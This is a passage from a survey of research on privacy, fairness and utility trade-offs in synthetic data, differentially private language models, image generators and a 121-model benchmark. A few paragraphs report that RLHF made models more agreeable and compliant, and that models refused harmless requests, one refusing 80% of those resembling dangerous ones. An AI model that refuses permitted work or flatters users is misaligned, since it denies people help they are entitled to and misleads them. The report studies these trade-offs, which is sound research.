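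Privacy noise widened the gaps for small groups and could also harm complex ones. When the groups were the same size, AIM gave worse results for the complex group at ε = 1 but not without privacy noise. PrivBayes did not show this effect, so the harm depends on the generator as well as on ε.

Andrey and colleagues then used census records on nearly 490,000 people in five US states, with about ten times as many white people as black people. They compared one model for everyone with a separate model for each combination of race and sex. The table gives AIM's error, which is the average total variation distance over pairs of columns, multiplied by 100.

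| Model and group | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, white men | 2.86 | 1.95 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| One model, black men | 8.60 | 8.22 | 11.04 | 12.03 |
| Separate models, white men | 2.57 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Separate models, black men | 8.12 | 4.44 | 2.92 | 2.98 |

With one model, the gap between white and black men fell from 8.9 without privacy to 5.7 at ε = 1. Privacy may not be the cause, because Andrey and colleagues had to adapt AIM themselves to make the non-private version. With a separate model for each group, the gap grew from 1.4 to 5.6, which is easier to explain. A separate model can fit a group's own pattern, but it learns from fewer records, so the same noise does more damage.

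Separate models were less helpful for training classifiers. Andrey and colleagues measured how much AUC a classifier lost when it learned from synthetic data instead of real data. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For black women, separate AIM models reduced the loss from 0.013 to 0.008 at ε = 10 but increased it from 0.019 to 0.027 at ε = 1. For black men, separate MST models increased the loss from 0.08 to 0.16 with or without privacy, even though they more than halved the error in pairs of columns without privacy.

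Separate models are therefore most promising with a flexible generator and a fairly loose privacy budget. Andrey and colleagues write that separate models do worse than a single model at ε = 1. The classifier results for black people match this, but separate models improved most of the fidelity figures even at that budget.

### Correcting unfairness after generation

A hospital could also release private synthetic data and let users correct unfairness themselves, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee if they use only the released data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight such corrections with AIM in *Where to Intervene?*, at twelve privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20. They used Adult, COMPAS, census records from Utah and a deliberately biased artificial dataset, and repeated each experiment 20 times with three kinds of classifier.

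Some corrections change the data before training. Reweighing, for example, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. In the earlier hiring example, group B was half of the applicants and 45% of all applicants were hired, so hired members of B would make up 22.5% of the table if hiring were unrelated to group. They made up 15%, so each would get a weight of 1.5.

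Other corrections penalise the classifier during training for gaps between groups, or change its predictions afterwards. Among the methods that change predictions, reject option classification changes only borderline ones. Equalised odds post-processing changes some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the groups' error rates.

Across about 21,000 comparisons for each measure, correction reduced two kinds of gap but not the third.

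| Gap between groups | Average change | Share of comparisons in which it shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true positive cases found | −0.12 | 73% |
| Share of people given a positive prediction | −0.09 | 74% |
| Accuracy | +0.02 | 40% |

Corrections after training gave the best balance of utility and fairness. On a score that weighted the two equally, they beat corrections before training in 73% of comparisons and corrections during training in 79%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that this is because they act directly on predictions and don't have to learn a correction from noisy records. The comparisons all come from four datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. A user who cared more about utility might prefer correction during training, which changed accuracy least.

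Learning fair representations, the most aggressive correction before training, brought two of the gaps close to zero but made classifiers much less accurate. On COMPAS, it sometimes removed one of the two outcomes from the training data, so no classifier could learn from that data.

In the main experiments, the corrections after training used real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, so a hospital that did the same would expose those patients. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the tests with private data in place of these records and reached the same conclusions. Utility still depended on the choice of generator. With MST, it stayed well below that of real data even at loose privacy budgets, and no correction restored it.

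*Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrections before training improve fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. On a table of law students, reweighing raised the fairness score of data from CTGAN by 21.5%, from 0.75 to about 0.91, and the score of real data by 5.7%, from 0.87 to about 0.92. The larger improvement on synthetic data mostly repaired unfairness that the generator had introduced.

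### Building fairness into a private generator

Correcting the data afterwards can waste the part of the privacy budget that the generator used to measure relationships the user then removes. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) therefore introduces PrivCI, a version of MST with a built-in fairness rule. The rule requires the outcome to be unrelated to a protected attribute among people with the same values in certain "admissible" columns. In hiring, for example, men and women with the same qualifications should have the same chance of a job.

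MST builds its tree one link at a time, choosing each link at random with a higher probability for strongly related columns. Before each choice, PrivCI excludes any link that would connect the protected attribute to the outcome by a path with no admissible column on it. In the paper's version of COMPAS, race is the protected attribute, reoffending is the outcome, and only age is admissible. If the tree already links race to the number of prior offences, PrivCI cannot link prior offences to reoffending.

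Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with PreFair, an earlier private generator that rules out certain links before building the tree. They used five tables: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, German credit records and law-school records. PrivCI raised a classifier's AUC by 0.04 to 0.10 on four tables and made no difference on Adult. It significantly reduced the gap in error rates only on the Dutch census and the law-school records. PrivCI therefore mainly improved utility, with about the same fairness.

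The fairness rule reduced fidelity. Ordinary MST, which does not have the rule, produced the data closest to the real records. The rule also does not guarantee equal error rates when the classifier is used on real people.

Users must also decide which columns are admissible. Prior offences are inadmissible in this version of COMPAS, but many people would consider them relevant to the risk of reoffending. Treating them as admissible would allow a larger racial gap in the synthetic data and probably make prediction more accurate.

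### High fairness with low accuracy

Liu and colleagues suggest that privacy and fairness can rise together while accuracy falls. They tested five generators on three tables of student records. Their fairness score is 1 minus the average of three gaps between groups. DECAF, a generator that uses a causal graph to remove unfair influences, achieved the best balance of privacy and fairness.

| Students | Fairness, real data | Fairness, DECAF | AUC, real data | AUC, DECAF |
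|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 school students | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 5,550 university students | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 21,792 law students | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

On the first two tables, classifiers trained on DECAF's data did no better than guessing, so their high fairness scores are as uninformative as DP-GAN's were in the IBM audit. The law-student result is better evidence that improving fairness can reduce accuracy, because that classifier still made useful predictions.

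The evidence for the privacy part of the claim is weaker. DECAF does not use differential privacy, and two of the four measures in the privacy score give higher scores to synthetic data that is farther from the real data, as in the IBM audit. PATE-GAN, the only generator with differential privacy (ε = 1), had the highest privacy score on two tables and tied for the lowest on the third, although its formal guarantee was the same for all three. Liu and colleagues also generated each synthetic table only once, so chance could have affected the generators' ranking, especially on the table with only 395 students.

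Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, found a similar problem in health data but did not test privacy. They ran five generators 150 times each on two tables, one of 10,000 people with heart-disease risk factors and one of 1,879 people, some with diabetes. They compared Asian patients with other ethnic groups.

On the diabetes table, classifiers trained on data from CopulaGAN had nearly equal accuracy across groups, with ratios mostly between 0.96 and 1.04. But the random forest's accuracy was similarly poor for all groups, at 54% overall compared with 91% when trained on real data, and its AUC was 0.50. With logistic regression, the ratio of error-rate measures between white and Asian patients was 2.17, where 1 means equality. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this disparity.

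TVAE, the non-private version of DP-TVAE, kept error rates closest to equal across groups on the same table. However, one example of its output contained no Asian patients. A classifier can have similar error rates for a group missing from its training data if that group resembles the others, but a doctor studying Asian patients would have no records to use. The error-rate ratios are also uncertain, because the test set had only about 376 people and Asian patients were the smallest group.

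### Why studies disagree on privacy and fairness

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether privacy makes synthetic data fairer. Angelozzi and Arcolezi describe one earlier comparison in which most of the four private generators reduced fairness, and another in which generators built from noisy counts often preserved or improved it. Both results can be correct because they depend on the choice of measure, generator and baseline.

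The choice of fairness measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the sick patients in group A and 60% of those in group B when trained on real data, but 60% and 50% when trained on private synthetic data. The parity gap halves from 20 points to 10, so privacy appears to have improved fairness, although detection is worse for both groups. By the measure of Andrey and colleagues, however, the synthetic data serve the two groups unequally, because group A loses 20 points and group B loses 10.

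In the extreme case, the classifier learns so little that it labels everyone healthy. It then misses every sick patient and raises no false alarms in either group, so both error rates are equal across groups. Training on DP-TVAE's output can produce such classifiers, since that output sometimes contains almost no examples of the rarer class.

A program can have the same false positive and false negative rates for two groups and still be more accurate for one of them. On the COMPAS records, a program that predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right about the 49% of black defendants and 61% of white defendants who did not. Its accuracy would differ by 12 points, even though its false positive rate would be 0% and its false negative rate 100% for both groups. This may help explain why the corrections that Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested reduced two other gaps but slightly widened the accuracy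 gap.

Privacy noise affects each generator design differently, so a result from one generator is weak evidence about the effects of privacy in general. PrivBayes and PATE-GAN changed class sizes in opposite directions on the same data. With AIM, privacy was associated with a smaller gap when one model covered everyone and a larger gap when each group had its own model.

The baseline determines how much of a change researchers attribute to privacy. In one test by Ganev and colleagues with images of handwritten digits, 8s were a tenth as common as the most common digit. PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even without privacy noise. Researchers who compared its private output with the real data would wrongly attribute the missing 8s to privacy rather than to the generator. The best baseline is the same generator with the noise turned off, but this comparison still misses the effects of other changes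 that privacy requires, such as DP-CTGAN's way of dividing columns.

The evidence is more consistent that strict privacy harms small groups in absolute terms, usually by giving them less faithful data or less accurate classifiers, as the theorem on long-tailed data would suggest. The gap between groups can still shrink if larger groups also lose a lot. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting each group's utility alongside the gap, with and without privacy noise.

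### What Adult and COMPAS cannot show

Many of these experiments use the same few public datasets, but their results are less comparable than they look. Ghahramanpour and Milani use seven columns of Adult, Angelozzi and Arcolezi use ten, and Zuo and colleagues use fourteen. Their COMPAS tables also differ, with 7,214 people in one study and 5,050 in another. A difference in scores between two studies may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data.

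Researchers usually reduce these datasets to two groups and a yes/no outcome. Angelozzi and Arcolezi did this partly because the fairness software they used supports only this format. Tests on the simplified data can miss harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, or to an ethnic group that the researchers have merged with others. They also reveal little about patients with rare combinations of diagnoses, for whom the noise added for privacy should matter most.

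The recorded outcomes also limit what the fairness scores mean. COMPAS records only the reoffending that the authorities detected, so if police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high. A classifier could match the records perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffended. Adult has a different limitation. Predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994 is not a decision that affects anyone, so a gap in predictions between groups does not show how many people would lose a loan or a job.

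With artificial data, researchers know exactly what bias they put in, but the results depend on how realistic that bias is. Alattal and colleagues treated the heart-disease table as real, but it was itself synthetic. Their scores on it therefore measure how well a second generator copied the first one's output, including any errors about small ethnic groups.

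## Experiments with language and image models

Researchers measure the five trust dimensions differently in text and images than in tables, because text and images have no columns of values to count.

For text, one form of fidelity is factual accuracy, the share of claims in a generated passage that a trusted source supports. For images, fidelity covers both realism and variety, which precision and recall measure separately. Utility is usually a language model's score on standard sets of questions, or the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images. The most obvious form of privacy loss is memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages or pictures from its training data, though membership inference, which detects whether an example was in the training data, can succeed without it. Researchers assess fairness by checking whether a language model's output agrees with stereotypes,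 or whether an image generator produces enough images of each group at similar quality. A robust model keeps working when someone rewords a prompt or slightly changes an image.

### A language model trained with differential privacy

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. It was then the largest model with downloadable weights trained with DP from the start. Google trained it with DP-SGD at ε = 2, using the same collection of 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

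The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a page or two of text), so someone whose address appears on 50 web pages has much weaker protection. Protection is also weaker for documents that are repeated in the training data, some of them up to seven times, because each copy counts separately. For a short document with seven copies, the effective privacy budget ε is about 14, and the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million.

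To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million training passages and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. They checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with small differences. Every earlier Gemma model did so at a detectable rate, but VaultGemma never did. If it had memorised more than about three in a million such passages, the test would probably have found one. The test would miss subtler leaks, such as a phone number in a reworded sentence.

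VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks, with GPT-2, a model from 2019, for comparison.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

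Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now gives about the same utility as non-private training did five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and an older training recipe.

Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power, suggest what it would take to close the gap. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that extra computation eventually stops helping a private model unless the developer also gets more data or accepts a larger ε. When 100 million people each contribute one sequence and ε = 1, the gains nearly end at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 114 million parameters.

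Extra computation helps partly because it allows larger batches, which dilute the noise in DP-SGD. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, and the noise across all its parameters had a total length of about 4% of the clipping limit. With batches of 1,000, the same noise would have been about 19 times the limit. But larger batches use each record more often, which weakens privacy, so increasing the batch size eventually stops helping when the number of records and ε are fixed.

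For the same amount of computation, the best model size is smaller with differential privacy than without it. DP-SGD limits the total length of a gradient but adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total. For 10²² operations, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best size is roughly 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

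The scaling laws for private training come from experiments on BERT models, which fill in missing words and are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots. However, Sinha and colleagues planned VaultGemma with a modified version of these laws, which predicted its final training error to within 1%. The utility gap therefore seems to come from limits on both data and computation, and adding only one will not close it.

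### Privacy and factual accuracy

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, which depends on remembering specific facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training with differential privacy makes models state more falsehoods. The researchers started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, because its training data are public and stop in 2020. They trained it further on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were not in its original training data.

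The researchers gave each resulting model the title of an article and had it write the text. They scored the text with FactScore, which uses another language model to split the text into single claims and check each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Further training without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
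| Further training, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Further training, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Original GPT-J | 32.9 | 52.1 |

All the private scores are significantly lower than the non-private ones, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Compared with the original model, training without DP raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points, while training at ε = 16 raised it by only 0.9 and training at ε = 8 lowered it slightly. The private models had therefore failed to learn most of the new facts. They did about as well as the non-private model on articles from GPT-J's original training data, so they had not forgotten old facts. A model that lacks the facts still writes a full article when asked, and a model used in a hospital might likewise write a patient's discharge summary without the relevant facts.

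Perplexity is a common measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. On many science topics, the model with ε = 16 had lower (better) perplexity than the non-private model but also a lower factual score. A developer who checked only perplexity could miss this drop in factual accuracy.

FactScore counts a true claim as an error if the article doesn't mention it, and it often disagreed with people. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 AI topics. Their agreement with one another was 0.57 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the automatic scorer on whether the article supported a claim was only 0.23 to 0.49.

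The students' ratings still follow the same pattern. On topics where both models' articles scored at least 50% on FactScore, the students found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. FactScore may therefore understate the harm, although 30 topics is a small sample.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise added for privacy causes errors by spreading the model's predictions more evenly across tokens. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the private models, it took more tokens to account for 90% of the probability, especially at stricter privacy budgets, so wrong tokens were more likely to appear.

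One experiment illustrated this with a simple model that counts which word follows which in invented statements. It added noise to every count and replaced negative counts with zero, which is also how PrivBayes inflates rare records. Suppose a food appears ten times with its true place and never with 24 other places, and the noise has an average size of three. Each zero count then becomes 1.5 on average, so the false places together have about 36 counts and the true place has about 10. The chance of generating the true place falls from 100% to about 22%.

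This is only an analogy, because DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead of counts. Flat predictions alone do not explain the errors either. The private model's predictions kept the tokens in the same order of likelihood on the old articles, and its accuracy barely changed, but on the new articles the order changed and errors became more common.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Over 15 passes through the data without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it did not learn the facts even with 60. These thresholds probably depend on the size of the training set, since VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 from a much larger set.

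VaultGemma had lower factual scores than Gemma 3, with 39.5 against 50.4 on the science articles and 43.2 against 51.9 on the AI articles. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than a version of GPT-2 that is older than those articles.

How much privacy conflicts with factual accuracy depends on how many training records contain a fact. Differential privacy by definition prevents a model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one record, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the date of a battle. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn facts that appear in many records, and more data and larger batches should help.

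### Side effects of reducing one risk

Developers often train an existing language model further to make it safer, fairer or more private, and this can affect qualities they did not target. In an early example, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to four models with up to seven billion parameters. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Scores for recognising immoral acts improved by 31%, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%.

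A greater tendency to say yes may explain two of these changes. The ethics test asked whether various acts were immoral, and the right answer was always yes. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with biased statements, and yes always counted as biased. A model that merely said yes more often would therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second. The researchers suggest that stereotypes and privacy leaks both increased because RLHF made the models more inclined to agree with users and comply with their requests.

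Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, ran a broader test on 32 modified models. They trained 18 by applying six methods to three base models, and downloaded the other 14 from earlier researchers. Each method targeted one of safety, fairness or privacy, and they measured its effects on the other two. They excluded tests where risks were so close to zero that percentage changes would mislead, leaving 166 tests.

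The untargeted risk changed significantly in 128 of the 166 tests (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45. Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results at this threshold. But some of the significant changes were smaller than 2%, so the 77.1% figure is a poor measure of how much harm the methods did. The researchers also compared repeated runs of the same trained models, so they did not measure how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

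Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained, methods for improving fairness made privacy worse in 14 of 17 tests and better in two. Methods for improving privacy had more mixed effects on fairness, making it worse in five of 15 tests and better in six. They tried only two methods for each goal, so the difference may reflect those methods more than any general relationship between fairness and privacy.

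The same method could also have opposite effects on different models. One safety method made a small Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% less like people's, but made those of a larger Llama model 9% more like people's. A developer therefore has to test each modified model rather than rely on results from another.

The choice of test also affects how private a model appears. After safety training, a model from the Mistral family was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information, but it revealed 60% more real email addresses when researchers prompted it with names and sample addresses. An audit that used only direct requests would have missed this increase.

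Some side effects may come from further training of any kind. To test this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a risk had risen and trained the same base models on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose by less than half as much in the other two. The original methods therefore probably caused most of the increase in risk in these cases.

They then tried to prevent this trade-off. They looked for neurons (small units inside the network) where raising the activity lowered one risk and increased the other. They found between 52 and 165 of these in each of five cases, and repeated the training with the associated parameters fixed. For example, a privacy method had raised the share of harmful instructions that a small Llama model did not refuse from 37% to 50%. With the parameters for 83 neurons fixed, the share was 42%.

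Across the five cases, this removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk, where more than 100% means the risk fell below its original level. The models still met their original targets, and their general knowledge barely changed. At least some of these conflicts therefore came from the training method. However, Meng and colleagues selected the cases and report only one untargeted risk for each, so another risk may have increased.

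Developers may also want a large model to inherit good properties from a small one. In *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025), small models labelled texts and larger ones learned from the labels. Fairness and robustness carried over well when the researchers trained both models for them, but privacy did not, probably because the larger model trains on the texts as well as the labels and can memorise the texts however private the small model is.

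### Fair sampling in private image generators

An image generator trained mostly on images of one group tends to produce mostly images of that group. Reweighting corrects this by giving images of the smaller group more influence during training, but DP-SGD limits the influence of every image. *PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two methods interfere.

If 10 of 100 images show a minority group, reweighting balances the groups by multiplying each minority gradient by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each majority gradient by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If every gradient has length 0.8 before reweighting and the clipping limit is 1, clipping then shortens each minority gradient from 4 to 1 but leaves each majority gradient at about 0.44, which undoes much of the correction.

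| Stage | Length, minority image | Length, majority image | Minority share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradients | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| After reweighting | 4.00 | 0.44 | 50% |
| After clipping | 1.00 | 0.44 | 20% |

Raising the clipping limit to 4 would preserve the balance but require four times as much noise. Clipping before reweighting would also preserve it, but a minority image could then contribute up to five times the limit, so the noise would be too small for the stated ε.

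Kim and colleagues avoid the conflict by separating the two steps. As in PATE-GAN, many "teacher" networks each train on a separate part of the private images, and the generator learns only from their combined feedback after the researchers add noise to it. Each teacher samples minority images more often, so it trains on equal numbers of images from each group. An image can affect only one teacher's feedback, however often that teacher uses it, so the extra sampling doesn't require more noise.

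One experiment added PFGuard to an existing private generator trained on handwritten digits at ε = 10, with rotated digits as an artificial minority group. This reduced the largest gap in a classifier's accuracy between the groups from 17 percentage points to 6, while overall accuracy stayed at 92.7%. Overall image quality fell slightly. Reweighting balanced the groups better, but it produced much worse images and weakened the privacy guarantee to ε = 13.

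A better method removed part of the conflict, but it is still limited when groups are small. With 1,000 teachers and only 500 minority images, at least half the teachers would have no minority images. The evidence also comes mainly from simple images of digits. Kim and colleagues found that private generators mostly did poorly on the harder fairness tests, especially with photographs of faces.

### Realism and variety in diffusion models

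Most modern image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Users can adjust the balance between realism and variety after training, using a method that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the caption (n₁) and once without it (n₀). It then removes

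n₁ + w · (n₁ − n₀),

where w is a number that the user chooses. At w = 0 the model simply follows the caption. Larger values exaggerate whatever the caption changes, which usually makes images clearer and more typical but less varied.

Idealised guidance multiplies the probability of each image by P^w, where P is the probability of the caption given that image. Suppose half of all dog photographs show the whole animal, with P = 0.9 for the caption "dog", and half show it partly hidden, with P = 0.6. The share of generated dogs shown whole rises from 50% without guidance to 77% at w = 3 and 98% at w = 10. Precision may improve, but recall falls because the generator rarely produces partly hidden dogs.

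The same effect can harm fairness. If a model associates the caption "surgeon" more strongly with men, a high w will make women rarer in its images than they were in the training data. A perfect model would need no guidance, because its images at w = 0 would already be realistic and varied. Better models may therefore weaken this conflict, but someone using a given model still has to choose w.

### Sharing images or classifiers

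A hospital that cannot share its photographs could release generated images, or only a classifier trained on them. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on photographs of celebrities and skin diseases, and on chest X-rays. It measured privacy by the share of training images that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of other images, so guessing would score 1%.

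Whether generated images or a classifier exposed more of the training images depended on the type of image. With celebrity faces, the attacker identified 8.7% of the training images from generated images and 1.2% from a classifier. With X-rays and a diffusion model, the figures were 15.3% from generated images and 40.6% from a classifier. Chung and colleagues suggest that faces are distinctive enough for an attacker to recognise near copies, whereas X-rays look much alike.

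Synthetic images could improve both utility and measured privacy on the skin photographs. A classifier trained on images from a diffusion model was 74.0% accurate and exposed 4.4% of the training photographs. One trained on the real photographs was 73.4% accurate and exposed 5.6%. These differences are small, and the diffusion model had already been trained on a huge collection of other images. It also had no formal privacy guarantee, so a stronger attack might expose more. A generator with differential privacy reduced the exposure from sharing images to 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 56.7%.

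Chung and colleagues also compared accuracy on lighter and darker skin. The first row of the table shows results for a classifier trained on real photographs without privacy protection, and the other rows show averages over several methods.

| Training | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, no privacy | 71.2% | 75.7% | 4.5 points |
| Real images with DP-SGD | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 points |
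| Synthetic images | 66.3% | 73.6% | 7.3 points |

Accuracy for darker skin was higher with synthetic images than with DP-SGD, which supports the paper's conclusion that synthetic images served darker skin better. However, accuracy was more equal across groups with DP-SGD, because it reduced accuracy most for the group that had started with higher accuracy.

### Generated images for robust classifiers

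Generated images can also make classifiers more robust. In adversarial training, developers alter each training image to cause an error and then train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. This works best with many images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small training photographs.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added millions of images to the CIFAR-10 training set, generated by a diffusion model trained on the same set. Their best classifier correctly labelled 66.1% of test images under attack, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier classifier that used no real images beyond CIFAR-10. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% with a newer diffusion model. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from about 85% to 89% in the first paper and 93% in the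 second.

These gains support Yang and colleagues' argument that, for such photographs, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes largely from training methods and limited data. They are much larger than the gains in the IBM audit, which tested random noise and did not use adversarial training. Other improvements in training may explain part of the increase, and accuracy under attack was still more than 20 points below accuracy on unaltered images.

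## Evidence from released models and datasets

Researchers can compare many settings in an experiment, but a company or public body must choose one before it releases a model or dataset. Released models and datasets are therefore evidence of which sacrifices their makers accepted, and sometimes of who objected.

### A test of 121 language models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. One score is for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and another is for answering harmless requests instead of refusing them. The developers had already chosen the trade-offs in training, and Deniz and colleagues mostly sent prompts and scored the replies. They did not ask users whether they objected to these trade-offs. The table shows five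 of the scores for six models.

| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Privacy | Fairness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 94.4 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 | 91.1 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
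| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 67.2 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 74.9 |

No model was best on everything. Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect opposite relationship and 0 would be none. Deniz and colleagues call this trade-off a "safety tax". The relationship is loose, accounting for only about 15% of the variation between models. For general safety, the correlation was −0.22.

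How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on the type of request. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest general safety score (99.3), refused about a third of harmless requests on average across four tests. It refused 80% in a test of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, but only 9% in a test of harmless questions with ambiguous or alarming wording.

Privacy was nearly unrelated to the other scores. Its correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and the only sizeable one was 0.38, with general safety. However, the privacy score averages four very different tests, which check whether a model reproduces email addresses from a public collection, fills in personal details from court cases, refuses to disclose information such as bank details, and judges privacy questions as people do. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, which would weaken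 the average's correlation with anything else. None of the four is a membership inference attack, and VaultGemma is one of the few released models with a stated privacy budget.

Deniz and colleagues also ranked the 15 best models under six sets of weights they chose themselves. GPT-5 mini came first with equal weights and with the weights for coding and content moderation, Claude Haiku 4.5 in healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash in customer service and GPT-4o in research. GPT-4o came fourteenth in coding. The leading group was more stable than the order within it. Under 10,000 random sets of weights, one of these four models came first 82% of the time.

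### Why comparing finished models can mislead

A correlation across finished models does not show what would happen if a developer changed one of them. Suppose a weak model resists 50% of jailbreaks and answers 60% of harmless requests, while a strong one resists 80% and answers 90%. Both scores are higher for the strong model, but making either model more cautious might still raise its jailbreak score by ten points and lower its score on harmless requests by ten.

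The way researchers choose models can also produce a negative correlation between two qualities, even if neither affects the other. Deniz and colleagues chose theirs by their positions on public leaderboards. A model that was vulnerable to jailbreaks and refused many harmless requests would be less likely to rank high, and so less likely to be included. Many of the models are also closely related. The five Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters all scored about 99 on jailbreaks and 79 on harmless requests, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

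Meng and colleagues found that reducing one risk often increased or decreased another. These effects could cancel out across 121 models, so the near-zero correlations for privacy do not show that developers can make a model safer without affecting its privacy.

Comparing successive versions from one company removes some of these differences but leaves many others. Privacy scores fell by more than two points between generations in five of seven model families. The largest fall, 21.7 points, was from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 that Deniz and colleagues label GPT-5. They also compare a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a much larger one. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores for resisting jailbreaks and for answering harmless requests both rose by at least 15 points. So the safety tax is not fixed, though nobody outside the company can tell which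 change in training reduced it.

The study comes closest to a controlled comparison with distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Llama 3.1-8B scored 56.9 for robustness to altered inputs, but a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 2.6. The score for handling unusual writing styles fell from 79.4 to 10.0, while the score for answering harmless requests barely changed. Deniz and colleagues explain that the new model learned only from its teacher's text and never from corrections to its own, which made it overconfident and sensitive to small changes.

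The collapse may be partly an artefact of the test. The questions have two or three answer options, so guessing would score about 47, and a score of 2.6 suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. Deniz and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which could have cut off a model that reasons at length. Another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6, so this kind of distillation does not always destroy robustness. The comparison is still a good reason to retest a model after distillation.

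### The 2020 US census

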